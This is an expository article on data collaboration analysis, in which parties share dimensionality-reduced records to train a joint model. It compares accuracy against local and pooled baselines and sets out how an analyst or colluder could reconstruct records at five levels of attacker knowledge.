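# Accuracy and reconstruction risk when parties share dimensionality-reduced data

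## What the parties share and why

Data collaboration analysis lets several organisations train one predictive model on records that they are not allowed to pool. Each organisation compresses its records with a function that it keeps secret and sends only the compressed version to a central analyst. The analyst converts the versions into a common form, trains a model on them and returns it to the organisations. Imakura and Sakurai first described the method in *Data collaboration analysis for distributed datasets* (2019), a short paper without experiments. Their 2020 paper, *Data Collaboration Analysis Framework Using Centralization of Individual Intermediate Representations*, added rules about who may hold what and reported the first tests.

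Imakura and Sakurai's motivating case was medical. One hospital may have too few patients, or too unbalanced a mix of them, to train a good model, and confidentiality stops it from sharing its records with other hospitals. Their 2020 tests included a small version of this problem, in which they divided 38 cancer samples, with 7,129 gene measurements each, between two parties (the organisations that hold the original records). A party training alone on its 19 samples classified 83.7% of new samples correctly, which is the local baseline. Training on all the original data in one place gave 97.1%, the central baseline, and data collaboration analysis gave 93.1%. Collaboration is worthwhile only if its accuracy is well above the local baseline.

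### Records, labels and compression

The data form a table in which each row is one record, such as a patient, a bookkeeping entry or an image, and each of the *d* columns is one feature. In the version of the protocol relevant here, the parties hold different rows with the same columns. Every record also has a label, and classification means using labelled records to learn a rule that predicts the labels of new ones.

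Handwritten digits make a convenient example because anyone can judge whether a rebuilt digit looks like the original. MNIST, a public collection widely used for testing, contains greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each record has 784 features and a label from 0 to 9. Suppose ten parties hold 100 digits each, as in the experiments of Suetake, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Data Integration via Kernel Methods for Data Collaboration Analysis*. A hundred digits are not many to learn from. For parties of this size, Imakura, Bogdanova and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy and Privacy Evaluations of Collaborative Data Analysis*, measured 75.5% accuracy for a party alone, 93.6% with all 1,000 originals pooled, and 92.8% when each party sent only 25 numbers per digit.

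Dimensionality reduction replaces the 784 numbers in each record with *q* numbers, where *q*, the retained dimension, is a smaller number such as 25, 16 or 4. At *q* = 16, a party's 78,400 pixel values shrink to 1,600 numbers. In the simplest methods, each of the *q* numbers is a weighted sum of the original features. Principal component analysis (PCA), the most common of these methods, picks the weights that keep as much as possible of the variation among the records. Kernel PCA and UMAP are nonlinear and do not reduce to one fixed set of weighted sums.

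None of these numbers has a physical meaning by itself, and Imakura and Sakurai expected institutions to share them more readily for that reason. But someone may still be able to reconstruct the pixels from them.

### One round of the protocol

Before compressing their data, the parties agree on an anchor dataset, a set of reference records with the same 784 features as their own data. All the parties hold this dataset, but the analyst does not. It can consist of public data, random numbers, or synthetic records interpolated between real ones, and it must have at least as many records as there are retained dimensions. The running example uses 1,000 anchor digits, 100 of each class.

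Each party then builds its private reduction map, *f*ᵢ, usually from its own records, and applies it to its own digits and to the anchor digits. The results are its intermediate representations. For example, Party 3 now has two tables with 16 columns each, one with 100 rows for its own digits and one with 1,000 rows for the anchors.

The party sends the analyst both tables, along with its 100 labels in plain form. The upload contains 17,700 numbers. Of these, 16,000 describe anchors, only 1,600 describe the party's own records, and the other 100 are the labels.

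The analyst uses the ten tables of compressed anchors to compute an alignment map, *g*ᵢ, for each party. The analyst then applies each map to that party's compressed digits and stacks the results into one table of 1,000 rows and 16 columns, with a label for each row. The analyst trains the joint model, *h*, on this table. Any learning algorithm can be used, because the compression does not depend on which model is trained afterward. Suetake and colleagues used a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

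Finally, the analyst sends each party *h* and that party's alignment map. To classify a new digit *x*, party 3 computes *h*(*g*₃(*f*₃(*x*))) on its own machines, without sharing the digit or the prediction.

The following table adapts the lists of permitted holdings that Imakura and Sakurai drew up in 2020 to the running example.

| Item | Size for one party | The party itself | Other parties | Analyst |
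|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 100 × 784 | Yes | No | No |
| Reduction map | 784 → 16 | Yes | No | No |
| Original anchor dataset | 1,000 × 784 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compressed records | 100 × 16 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compressed anchors | 1,000 × 16 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Labels | 100 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alignment map | 16 → 16 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Joint model | one for all parties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
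| New records and predictions | any number | Yes | No | No |

The protection depends on the gaps in the last column. The analyst has the output of every reduction map but the input of none. Imakura and Sakurai reasoned that approximating a map requires both its input and its output, and that approximating the original records requires the map. They therefore added a third rule, that the analyst must not collude with any party. Every party holds the original anchors, so if even one shared them with the analyst, the analyst would have the input-output pairs for all the others.

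The privacy claim is also narrow. In the 2020 paper, privacy means that others cannot obtain the entries of the original data, even approximately, and Imakura and Sakurai explicitly excluded the statistics of a dataset. Sugawara, Kawamata and colleagues (2026) state in *Single-Round Clustered Federated Learning via Data Collaboration Analysis for Non-IID Data* that the protection comes from the design of the protocol and the difficulty of inverting the maps. They note that it is not a formal guarantee like differential privacy, which mathematically bounds how much any one record can influence what is released.

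In their own work, the analyst uses the plain labels alone to work out the class mix at each of 100 parties and group similar parties together. This is useful for training, but it also means that a hospital whose labels are diagnoses reveals to the analyst how common each diagnosis is among its records, whatever it does to the other columns.

Nakayama, Kawamata and colleagues (2025) note in *Data collaboration for causal inference from limited medical testing and medication data* that a party can discard its reduction map so that no one can steal it. That works if the collaboration ends in a single estimate, as theirs did. But a party that wants to classify new records needs the map every time, so it must guard the map for as long as the model is in use.

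### Why every party has its own map

Each of the ten parties compresses its digits with its own map. If they all used one map, their compressed digits would fit together without anchors or alignment, but any party could use the map to reconstruct the others' data from their uploads, and a leak from one party would expose all ten. Nosaka, Suetake and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Data Perturbation with Noisy-Anchor Alignment for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning*, analyzed the extreme case, in which the common transformation only rotates and shifts the data and keeps all *d* dimensions. An analyst who learns that transformation from one party can recover every other party's records exactly. Reducing 784 numbers to 16 discards information, so the recovery is only approximate, but a leak of the shared map would still expose every party.

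Separate maps confine the damage but make the parties' data incompatible. Each party derives its map from its own 100 digits, so the maps differ even if everyone uses the same method with the same *q*. The fifth number in a row might mostly reflect a digit's slant at one party and the size of its lower loop at another. If two parties compressed the same image, they would send different rows, and two similar digits at different parties may end up far apart after compression. A classifier trained on the uploads, stacked without adjustment, would have to handle ten incompatible encodings in the same columns.

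To repair this, the analyst needs rows that correspond across the uploads. No two parties hold the same private records, so the analyst uses the anchors. Row 57 of the compressed anchors, for example, describes the same original image in all ten uploads. The analyst looks for maps that bring the ten versions of each anchor close together, then applies those maps to the private rows.

The analyst uses agreement on the anchors as a proxy for agreement on the private records, and the proxy is better when the anchors resemble real data. Random noise makes a safe anchor dataset, but Imakura and Sakurai (2024), in *FedDCL*, report that anchors distributed more like the original records improve the resulting model. Nakayama and colleagues warn, however, that such anchors could leak statistics of the original data.

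### Federated learning, and the uses so far

Federated learning is the better-known way to train on scattered records. A server sends a model to all parties, each party improves it on its own records and returns the new parameters, the server averages them, and the process repeats. The records stay where they are, but the parties must remain in contact for many rounds. Imakura and Sakurai point out in *FedDCL* that medical data may sit on servers cut off from outside networks, which makes this contact very hard to arrange. With data collaboration analysis, a hospital could carry its upload out on a storage device. The method is usually called "single-round", which is fair if only training is counted. Each party uploads once and receives the model once, but the parties must first agree on the anchors among themselves.

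The analyst also keeps a reusable dataset and can apply a different algorithm to it next year without asking the parties for anything. However, as Nosaka and colleagues observe, the uploads stay with the analyst, so a secret that leaks years later can still unlock them. Federated learning can leak too, since attackers can sometimes infer training data from model updates, but its server never holds a row for each person.

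Published applications cover several fields, mostly as research trials:

- In medicine, Nakayama and colleagues estimated how far two drugs lower uric acid, using records from Tsukuba University Hospital for 2014 to 2020. The institutions were simulated, since all the data came from one hospital that the researchers divided into parts. Their estimates came close to those from the pooled data. They also mention an earlier collaboration between a hospital and a city on predicting diabetes.
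- In accounting, Mashiko, Kawamata and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System*, looked for suspicious journal entries in the real books of eight Japanese medical corporations, into which they had inserted artificial anomalies.
- In recommendation, Yanagi, Ikeda and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving recommender system using the data collaboration analysis for distributed datasets*, predicted users' ratings on two public datasets. They turned each rating into a row that identifies the user and the item, with the rating itself as the label. Accuracy improved as more parties joined.

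In the accounting study, the advantage of data collaboration analysis over federated learning depended on how the records were spread among the parties. It beat two federated methods in most comparisons when each corporation kept its own entries, with its own bookkeeping habits. When the researchers shuffled the entries evenly among eight parties, federated averaging did better, with an average precision (a score for ranking true anomalies first, where 1 is perfect) of 0.614 against 0.512 for data collaboration analysis. Neither reached the 0.686 achieved with pooled data.

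Mashiko and colleagues used PCA and set the retained dimension *q* to one less than the number of input columns. Dropping one dimension removes next to nothing, so protection depends almost entirely on keeping the map secret.

### What *q* and the method decide

Before uploading, each party must choose a reduction method and a value of *q*. Both choices affect the 1,600 uploaded numbers. The classifier can learn only from these numbers, and an attacker has only these numbers and any prior knowledge to reconstruct the digits from.

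Suetake and colleagues measured both accuracy and reconstruction risk with ten parties holding 100 digit images each. They assumed the analyst had obtained the original images of 300 anchors, all zeros, ones and twos, and had used them to learn how to reverse a party's compression. To measure the risk, they counted how often a separate classifier correctly recognised the rebuilt images of the digits 3 to 9. With PCA at *q* = 4, the collaboration classified 39.4% of test digits correctly, and the separate classifier recognised 26.7% of the rebuilt images. At *q* = 16 the figures were 82.4% and 63.2%, and at *q* = 64 they were 85.9% and 83.4%. Raising *q* from 16 to 64 increased accuracy by 3.5 points and recognition of the rebuilt images by 20 points.

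The choice of reduction method matters as much as the number of dimensions, *q*. With UMAP at *q* = 64, the attacker's rate was only 15.3%, barely above the 14.3% he would get if every rebuilt image looked like the same one of the seven digits. But the classifier's accuracy was 59.8%, well below what PCA achieved with a quarter as many dimensions. A party therefore has to choose a method and a *q* that together leave enough information in each row for the classifier but too little for an attacker to rebuild the record.

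## Deciding who might reconstruct the records

How well someone can rebuild a party's records depends largely on what that person knows besides the upload. A party therefore has to decide which attacker it is worried about before it measures the risk. The analyst is the obvious candidate, because it holds every party's upload. A thief who copies the analyst's server would have them all too.

Most of the research assumes that attackers are honest but curious, meaning they follow the protocol but try to work out private data from what they receive. Attackers who break the protocol are harder to analyse, and Nosaka, Takano and Yoshise's *Data Collaboration Analysis with Orthonormal Basis Selection and Alignment* leaves protection against them as an open research question.

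The table orders attackers by how close they come to having matched pairs of original and compressed rows, because an attacker can learn a reduction map from such pairs. Attackers at every level also know which reduction method the parties used.

| Level | What the attacker has | How it might get this | What it can do if the map is linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compressed records, compressed anchors, labels | By being the analyst, or by breaching its server | See which records resemble each other |
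| 2 | Also the valid range of the values | Sensor limits, published reference ranges | Estimate the overall level of a record, if levels dominate the variation |
| 3 | Also similar original records | Public data, its own customers or patients | Estimate the map from the way features vary together |
| 4 | Also some original anchors | A partial leak | Rebuild records that resemble those anchors |
| 5 | Also all original anchors | One colluding party | Calculate the map exactly, if the anchors are varied enough |

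### Level 1: the upload alone

Imakura and colleagues proved three theorems in 2021 about who can infer a party's records. Under Theorem 2, an honest-but-curious analyst cannot infer the records unless it colludes with a party. The proof relies on Imakura and Sakurai's earlier reasoning that the analyst has the map's outputs but not its inputs. Imakura and colleagues add that knowing the method doesn't help either, because the party built the map from its own private records.

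An analyst who knows nothing beyond a party's upload cannot determine the party's records from it. Let *X* be the records, *A* the anchors and *F* the matrix of the party's linear map, so that the party uploads *XF* and *AF*. For any invertible *d* × *d* matrix *M*, the records *XM*⁻¹, the anchors *AM*⁻¹ and the map *MF* would produce the same upload, so infinitely many datasets fit it. Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009), in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, likewise accept that an attacker without prior knowledge can do very little, but they consider it unreasonable in many situations to assume that the attacker has none.

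The proof of Theorem 2 rules out one way to recover the records but does not establish a minimum error for the analyst's best guess. Segalini, Soi and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECOY* that several datasets may fit the same upload and still lie close together. Any of them is then a good reconstruction. Most of the alternatives that *M* generates are impossible, with negative pixel values or patients aged 4,000. The analyst can rule out some of them with each fact they know about plausible records.

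The claim that knowing the method doesn't help someone reconstruct the records is the weakest part of the proof. A PCA map depends on the private records only through the averages and covariances of their features. Similar records from elsewhere have similar averages and covariances, so someone who holds them can approximate the map without seeing any of the private records.

Compressed records also gain little protection from looking meaningless. Nosaka, Takano and Yoshise displayed face images after compression to 300 numbers, and the pictures were unrecognisable. But a person's failure to recognise a picture is very weak evidence of what an attacker can calculate from the numbers. Compression partly preserves distances, for example. If the columns of *F* are perpendicular and of unit length, as in PCA, two similar records stay close after compression, so the analyst can spot near-duplicates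 and clusters without knowing any original value.

In Theorem 3, Imakura and colleagues conclude that if *c* parties take part, up to *c* − 2 curious parties can pool their knowledge and still not infer the records of any particular outsider. The colluders see the anchors, their own alignment maps and the joint model. The model reflects contributions from at least two outsiders, which the colluders cannot tell apart. With *c* − 1 colluders, only one outsider is left, and Imakura and colleagues acknowledge in the proof that the colluders can infer that party's records by solving an inverse problem.

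When *c* is 2, a single curious party already amounts to *c* − 1 colluders, so the theorem does not protect two hospitals from each other. Nosaka, Takano and Yoshise restate the result for any single curious party without a condition on the number of parties. Even with three or more parties, the proof only covers whether a curious party can tell which of two hospitals a patient attended, and it sets no limit on how accurately the patient's record can be reconstructed.

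Theorem 4 covers collusion between a party and the analyst. Imakura and colleagues accept that the colluders can then work out the map. The remaining protection is ε-DR privacy, which requires rebuilt records to stay at least a distance ε from the originals, either on average or for every record. Imakura and colleagues argue that a map from *d* numbers to fewer must lose information, so nobody can recover the data exactly.

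That is right on average, but ε can be zero for an individual record, as Imakura and colleagues acknowledge, because a record may lie entirely within the directions that the map keeps. In their MNIST test, with PCA at *q* = 25 and a stolen map, the best-rebuilt digit differed from its original by only about 7 millionths of its own length. Theorem 4 sets no minimum value for ε, so a party cannot use the theorem to judge its most exposed record without measuring that record.

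### Level 2: the range of valid values

Segalini and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from an ordinary piece of knowledge, the range within which the values must lie. In their setting, a single data owner pays an outside provider to train a forecasting model. The inputs, such as weather records, are public. The target the model should predict, such as a building's electricity consumption over a day, is confidential, and the owner encodes it before sending it. Data collaboration analysis does the reverse, compressing the inputs and leaving the labels plain.

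The provider knows the type of encoding and a valid range from *a* to *b*, such as the capacity of the building's grid connection. It has no original targets and no access to the encoder. The attack estimates the level of each target, meaning the average of its values. On a day of high consumption a building tends to use more electricity at most hours, so differences in level often account for most of the variation among targets. An encoding that is useful for learning has to keep this variation, even if it hides which direction it lies in. The provider then proceeds as follows:

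1. It runs PCA on the encoded targets to find the direction in which they vary most.
2. It gives each target a score, which is its position along that direction.
3. It rescales the scores so that the lowest equals *a* and the highest equals *b*.
4. It uses the rescaled score as the estimate of every value in that target.

Suppose the range is 10 to 60 kilowatts and three days have scores of −4, 0 and 6. The estimated levels are 10, 30 and 60 kilowatts. But the sign of a PCA score is arbitrary, so the correct levels may instead be 60, 40 and 10. Someone who knew that one of the days was a holiday could probably tell which set is right.

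Segalini and colleagues showed that if the true levels reach both ends of the range, no estimated level is wrong by more than 2*e* + Δ, once the choice between the estimates and their mirror image is settled. Here *e* is the largest gap between the scores and the levels after shifting and rescaling, and Δ is how far the provider's range extends past the true range on each side. If the relationship is exactly linear and the provider has the exact range, it recovers every level perfectly.

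They also gave a condition under which PCA finds the right direction. The condition is that ρ, the ratio of the strongest variation that the levels leave unexplained to the variation that they explain, is below 1. The typical error from picking a slightly wrong direction is then at most ρ/√(1 − ρ²) standard deviations of the levels. At ρ = 0.5 that is 0.58 standard deviations, to which the provider must add any error from the range. A secret rotation of the encoded targets does not change ρ, so it does not weaken the attack.

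In tests on four public time-series datasets, Segalini and colleagues divided the attacker's mean squared error by the error of always guessing the midpoint of the range. A score of 1 means the attack did no better than this guess. The average score was 0.67 against both SiloFuse, which encodes data with a neural network trained to compress and restore them, and a secret random projection, which multiplies the data by a random matrix. It was 0.61 against a secret rotation.

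These gains are moderate. A score of 0.61 means the typical error was about 22% smaller than with the midpoint guess. The test favoured the attacker, who had the tight minimum and maximum of the real data and always received the better of the two mirror images. Results also varied by dataset, and on one of the four, no attack on the rotated targets beat the midpoint guess. Still, the provider had no examples, and keeping the encoder secret did not stop its attack.

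Whether this matters for compressed inputs depends on the table. The level of an MNIST digit is its average brightness, so the attack would return a uniform grey square that roughly matches the amount of ink but can't distinguish a 3 from an 8. A row of 24 hourly glucose readings is more exposed because its average is itself sensitive. The average of a row that mixes age, sex and blood values is meaningless. Plain PCA also saves the attacker the first step, since the first column of the party's upload is the score along its direction of greatest variation. Many parties multiply their PCA map by a random rotation to mix the columns, but an attacker can recover that column by running PCA again.

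### Level 3: similar original records

An analyst may already hold records from the same kind of population, such as a public dataset or the records of another hospital's patients. These records can help with reconstruction even if the analyst doesn't use the upload. On the Heartbeat dataset, Segalini and colleagues found that averaging the targets from two leaked time series gave an estimate over a thousand times more accurate than the midpoint of the valid range.

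In *An Attacker’s View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (2006), Liu, Giannella and Kargupta studied an owner who multiplies every record by one secret rotation matrix *R* and releases the result. A rotation turns the whole cloud of records without changing its shape. If the original records vary most along one direction, the rotated records vary most along the rotated version of that direction, and by the same amount. The same is true of the direction with the second-most variation, the third-most and so on.

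The attacker therefore runs PCA separately on its reference records and the released data, ranks each set of directions by variation, and pairs directions of the same rank. If the columns of *Z* are the reference directions and those of *W* the released ones, both in ranked order, then *R* = *WDZ*ᵀ, where *D* is a diagonal matrix of plus and minus signs. PCA does not determine these signs, so with *n* features there are 2ⁿ candidates for *R*. Liu and colleagues tried each one on the reference records and kept the one whose output distribution was most similar to that of the released data.

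They tested the attack on census records with three attributes: age, years of education and weekly working hours. Using a sample from the same census that was 5% as large as the private data, the attacker recovered records close to the originals. Across samples of 2% to 20%, the average error stayed under 14% of a record's length and shrank as the sample grew.

The search over signs took 143 seconds with two features and about 35 hours with twelve, on the hardware of the time. Each extra feature doubles the work, so sixteen would have taken over three weeks. But an attacker can often avoid this search. If the scores along a direction have a long tail on one side, comparing the tails is enough to determine that direction's sign.

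Liu and colleagues identified two cases in which the attack fails. If the data vary by nearly the same amount in several directions, small estimation errors change the order of those directions and the attacker pairs the wrong ones. If the distribution looks the same when mirrored, the attacker cannot determine the signs of the directions.

They also proposed replacing the rotation with a random projection as a remedy. They calculated that the released data then vary equally in all directions, so PCA has nothing to match. But that calculation averages over many possible random matrices, while an owner draws one matrix and applies it to every record. The released table therefore still has a dominant direction, and Segalini and colleagues' measurement of 0.67 against random projection confirms that an attacker can use it.

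Liu and colleagues worked with rotations, which keep all the features. The attack is even simpler against a party that reduces with PCA. The attacker runs PCA on its reference records and uses the leading *q* directions to estimate the party's map. The estimate's accuracy depends on how stable those directions are from one sample to another. For two different sets of 100 digits, the first few directions would probably agree well and the sixteenth much less.

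An analyst in data collaboration analysis also has the advantage of receiving the labels in plain form. A linear map turns the average of a group of records into the average of their compressed versions. With digit data, the analyst can average the compressed 7s in a party's upload and the original 7s in its reference records to get an approximate input-output pair for that party's map. The ten digit classes give ten such pairs for each party.

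### Level 4: part of the anchor dataset

A leaked anchor gives the attacker an exact input-output pair, because the compressed anchors arrive in a known order.

Partial anchor leakage is most dangerous for records that resemble the leaked anchors. Suppose a party compresses two features, *u* and *v*, into the single number 0.6*u* + 0.8*v*, and the attacker knows only that the anchor (10, 5) became 10. This does not determine the two weights, but the attacker can assume that private records have the same proportions as the anchor. If the private record (20, 10) arrives as 20, the attacker doubles the anchor and recovers the record exactly. If the private record (5, 10) arrives as 11, the same method gives (11, 5.5), which is badly wrong.

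The attacker can do the same thing for many rows by fitting a decoder, a function that predicts original rows from compressed ones. A linear decoder has only *q* + 1 numbers to estimate for each pixel, so at *q* = 16 it can be fitted with 17 suitable anchors, whereas determining the map itself takes up to 785. More anchors improve the decoder. Suetake and colleagues used this kind of learned reversal, assuming that 300 of 1,000 anchors had leaked.

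Decoders also work against nonlinear maps. Segalini and colleagues leaked some original targets together with their encoded versions and trained decoders on the pairs. On one dataset, two leaked time series lowered the reconstruction error against SiloFuse to 0.12 times that of guessing the midpoint, and 128 lowered it to about 0.02. Their own stronger encoding kept the error much higher with two leaked series, but with 128 the error also fell to about 0.02. They attribute this to the owner applying one fixed function to every record, which a provider can learn to reverse if it sees enough pairs. A party's reduction map is also a fixed function, so it can be learned in the same way.

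Giannella and colleagues worked out how much an attacker can learn from a few known records when the secret map is a rotation. Their attacker doesn't know which released row belongs to which known record. For instance, a few patients might pool their own files, each knowing only that their file is somewhere in the dataset. A rotation preserves lengths and distances, so the attacker looks for released rows whose lengths and distances from each other match those of the known records. An analyst with anchors can skip this step because the anchors come in an agreed order.

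The attacker then recovers exactly the part of every other record that is a combination of the known records. The attacker knows the length of the remainder but not its direction, and has to pick a direction at random. If only two directions are unknown, the remainder lies somewhere on a circle, and the chance of an estimate within a relative error ε is (2/π) arcsin(ε/(2*s*)), where *s* is the length of the remainder as a share of the record's length. With ε = 0.1, the chance is 16% if *s* = 0.2 and 100% if *s* is 0.05 or less. Liu and colleagues had used this expression for any number of unknown directions, which overstates the attacker's chance when there are more than two. Giannella and colleagues later corrected it.

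The attacker can calculate *s* from the released data alone, so it knows in advance which records it can rebuild well. On a real dataset with 16 features, four known records were enough to estimate another record to within 7% with probability above 0.8. A reduction map distorts distances somewhat, which would make both the matching and the estimate less precise.

### Level 5: all the anchors, through one colluding party

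With one party's help, the attacker has every anchor. In the two-feature case, it now also learns that the anchor (5, 10) became 11. Calling the unknown weights *a* and *b*, it has two equations:

10*a* + 5*b* = 10
5*a* + 10*b* = 11

The solution, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8, is the party's secret map. If the second anchor had been (20, 10), it would have become 20, and the second equation would have repeated the first. So the anchors must point in different directions. If the party also subtracts a constant before uploading, such as its average, there are three unknowns, so the attacker needs a third anchor that is not on a straight line with the other two.

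The general calculation is the same. Let *B* = *AF* be a party's compressed anchors. Multiplying both sides by *A*ᵀ and then by the inverse of *A*ᵀ*A* gives

*F* = (*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*B*.

The attacker has everything on the right-hand side. The inverse exists when *A* has full column rank, meaning no feature in the anchors is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least *d* anchors. If there is an unknown constant, the attacker first subtracts the column averages from both tables. The anchors must then have full column rank after the subtraction, which requires at least *d* + 1 of them. For 784 pixels the minimum is 785, which the 1,000 anchors in the running example meet.

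Real digits do not quite meet the condition, because some corner pixels are blank in every image. The attacker cannot find the weights for those pixels, but does not need them, because the private digits are blank there too. A shortage of rank protects only the features, or combinations of features, that vary in the private records but not in the anchors.

Nosaka and colleagues proved the corresponding result for rotations in August 2026. In their protocol, each party applies its own secret rotation and shift to both its records and the anchors. If the centred anchor dataset has full column rank and one party discloses it, the analyst can calculate every other party's rotation and shift exactly, then reverse them to obtain the original records. If the parties add noise to their private records, the analyst still recovers the rotations exactly, and the noise is the only protection left. Nosaka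 and colleagues counter this by adding noise to the compressed anchors, so that the analyst can only estimate the rotations and shifts.

A colluding party can help the analyst reconstruct the other parties' records without handing over the anchors. In the same paper, Nosaka and colleagues show that alignment with noise-free anchors converts every party's upload into the form it would have had under one chosen party's rotation and shift. If the analyst chooses the colluder, the analyst can use the colluder's map to undo every upload. A party that guards its map carelessly therefore puts the others' records at risk as well as its own. When the maps reduce dimensionality, the conversion is only approximate unless they all keep the same directions.

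Recovering the map is not enough to recover the record, because a reducing map, unlike a rotation, discards part of the record. In the two-feature case, an attacker who knows the weights and receives the number 20 knows only that 0.6*u* + 0.8*v* = 20. The true record (20, 10) satisfies this equation, but so do (0, 25) and (12, 16).

The attacker can still choose sensibly among the candidates. With no other information, it usually picks the shortest one, (12, 16), which is 10 units from the truth. If it knows that the party's average record is (18, 11), it picks the candidate closest to that average, (18.24, 11.32), which is 2.2 units from the truth. Imakura and colleagues used this second rule when they simulated a stolen map, assuming that the thief also had the party's average. On real data, the remaining error depends on how many dimensions the party kept and how much its records vary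 in the directions it dropped.

The face experiments of Nosaka and colleagues show that even a large reduction may protect little. They first reduced images of 12,288 values to 400 numbers with a public map, then applied the secret rotations. In the noise-free control, the attacker knew the rotation and recovered the 400 numbers exactly, but not the original pixels. A face recognition program then tried to match each rebuilt face to a different photograph of the same person among ten candidates. It succeeded 55.7% of the time on one dataset and 60.2% on the other, compared with 10% for random guessing.

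### Which attacker to plan for

The analyst could obtain the anchors without colluding with any of the parties. Theorem 2 depends on the analyst not having the inputs, which is less safe to assume when the anchors are public data. An analyst who suspects which public dataset the parties used can test the guess if it can also work out the order of the rows. With 1,000 anchors and at most 785 unknowns for each retained number, the right dataset fits a linear map perfectly and a wrong one almost certainly does not.

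The parties also have to send the anchors to each other. Imakura and colleagues note that an eavesdropper on unencrypted connections is in almost the same position as a party colluding with the analyst. Encryption prevents eavesdropping, but a stolen laptop or a careless employee at any one party would have the same effect as collusion.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of parties, and no party can check how well the others protect the anchors. If each of ten parties had a 2% chance of leaking the anchors over the life of the uploads, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%.

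For a linear map, a cautious party should therefore assume an attacker at level 5 and ask whether it could accept what that attacker would reconstruct. Assuming a lower level is reasonable only when the parties have specific grounds, for example if they generated the anchors from random numbers, exchanged them over encrypted connections and deleted them after the upload. Even then, the analyst probably knows the valid range of the values and can often find similar records, so assuming level 1 is rarely justified.

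## Measuring accuracy and measuring reconstruction

A party deciding whether it could accept what a level 5 attacker would reconstruct needs to measure how much better the joint model is and how much of the records the attacker recovers. Either score means little unless the party also knows what score it, or the attacker, could reach without the upload.

### Accuracy between two baselines

Accuracy is the share of new records that a model classifies correctly. With ten equally common classes, guessing gives 10%. But if 95% of patients are healthy, a model that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate even though it identifies no sick patients. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases, so this model scores 50%. Nosaka and colleagues used balanced accuracy to measure how well a joint model detects smiles in face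 images.

A collaboration also has to beat the local baseline, because a party that trains alone exposes nothing. The central baseline marks the other end of the scale. Without it, a party could not tell whether a joint model with 60% accuracy suffers from the compression or whether the task is simply hard. The two combine into one number:

share of the gap closed = (collaboration − local) / (central − local)

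The result is 0 if the collaboration matches local training and 1 if it matches pooling. In Imakura and Sakurai's small cancer test, collaboration closed 70% of the gap between local training and pooling. In a test by Imakura and colleagues that reduced each digit to 25 numbers, it closed 96%.

The share can also be negative. When Suetake and colleagues had parties predict the latitude of indoor positions, the typical error was 28.5 for a party working alone and 13.4 with pooled data. The best collaboration using kernel PCA had an error of 43.7, which was worse than working alone.

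Both baselines must use the same learning algorithm as the joint model. Suetake and colleagues trained a random forest on 200 pooled digits and reached 68.0% accuracy, less than the 75.5% that Imakura and colleagues got from 100 digits with kernel ridge regression. Comparing the local baseline from one paper with the joint accuracy from the other could make a collaboration look far less or far more useful than it is.

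Researchers usually average accuracy over the parties, which can hide a party that gains nothing from the joint model. A hospital with 10,000 patients has a much higher local baseline than a clinic with 100, yet both risk having their data reconstructed. Each party should therefore compare the joint model's accuracy with that of its own local model.

### Distance between the original and the rebuilt record

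Let *x* be an original record, *x̂* the attacker's reconstruction, and ‖*x* − *x̂*‖ the straight-line distance between them. For each measure in this section, the table gives the value for a perfect copy and for an attacker who ignores the upload.

| Measure | Perfect copy | Attacker who ignores the upload |
|---|---|---|
| ε-DR privacy, average form | 0 | Average distance of the records from their mean |
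| ε-DR privacy, worst-record form | 0 | 1, if the attacker returns a blank record |
| Normalised squared error | 0 | 1 |
| Label-match rate | Accuracy of the classifier on originals | 1 / number of classes tested |
| Identity linkage | Accuracy of the face matcher on originals | 1 / size of the line-up |

The average form of ε-DR privacy comes from Nguyen, Zhuang and colleagues (2019), in *AutoGAN-based Dimension Reduction for Privacy Preservation*. They considered a company that sends compressed photographs of its staff to a server that controls access, and wanted to stop the server from rebuilding the faces. A reduction map *f* satisfies their requirement if

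E[dist(*x*, *x̂*)] ≥ ε, where *x̂* = *R*(*f*(*x*)).

E is the average over records drawn from the same population, dist is a chosen distance, and *R* is the attacker's reconstruction function. Every map satisfies the requirement with ε = 0, so the label "ε-DR private" is uninformative without the value of ε.

Readers can't interpret a reconstruction error without knowing the error of a trivial guess. Nguyen and colleagues measured squared distance on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and trained their compression to push the rebuilt faces away from the originals. The largest average distances they could force on two face datasets were 0.063 and 0.0384. An attacker can always return the average face, so the error of that guess is the natural maximum, and even these small distances could be close to it. Their attacker's reconstructions of different people were nearly identical, which suggests that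 it was returning something close to an average face. But without the average face's error, readers can't tell how close 0.063 is to full protection.

Imakura and colleagues added the worst-record form. They measured distance relative to the length of the record and required that, for every record in the dataset,

‖*x* − *x̂*‖ / ‖*x*‖ ≥ ε.

The smallest distance can depend on a handful of records. In a test where the attacker had stolen the PCA map, Imakura and colleagues removed every digit that the attacker could rebuild to within a given threshold and counted the rest. Removing about three digits in 10,000 raised the minimum distance 28-fold. The attacker rebuilt 2.5% of the digits to within 1% of their length, 23% to within 10%, and 84% to within half. A party learns more from a few such percentages than from the minimum or the average alone.

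### An exposed record behind a safe average

Suppose a party has five patients with two laboratory values each: A (62, 56), B (55, 30), C (39, 42), D (51, 33) and E (43, 39). The average patient is (50, 40). The party uses PCA to reduce each patient's values to one number, a weighted sum of their differences from the average. The weights are 0.6 and 0.8 because the patients vary most in that direction. Patient A's number is 0.6 × 12 + 0.8 × 16 = 20, and the other four patients each have −5.

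An attacker who has the weights and the average multiplies each number by the weights and adds the average back. For patient A this gives (50 + 12, 40 + 16) = (62, 56), which matches A's record exactly. The other four all come out as (47, 36). The errors for A to E are 0, 10, 10, 5 and 5, and their average is 6.

If the party had set ε = 5, measured as plain distance, it would pass the average form and fail the worst-record form by a wide margin. Patient A is exposed because A's record is so unlike the others that it accounts for four-fifths of the variation along the direction PCA chose, so the map points almost straight at A. In a small dataset, an unusual patient's record can shift the map towards itself and become the easiest to reconstruct.

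### Normalised squared error

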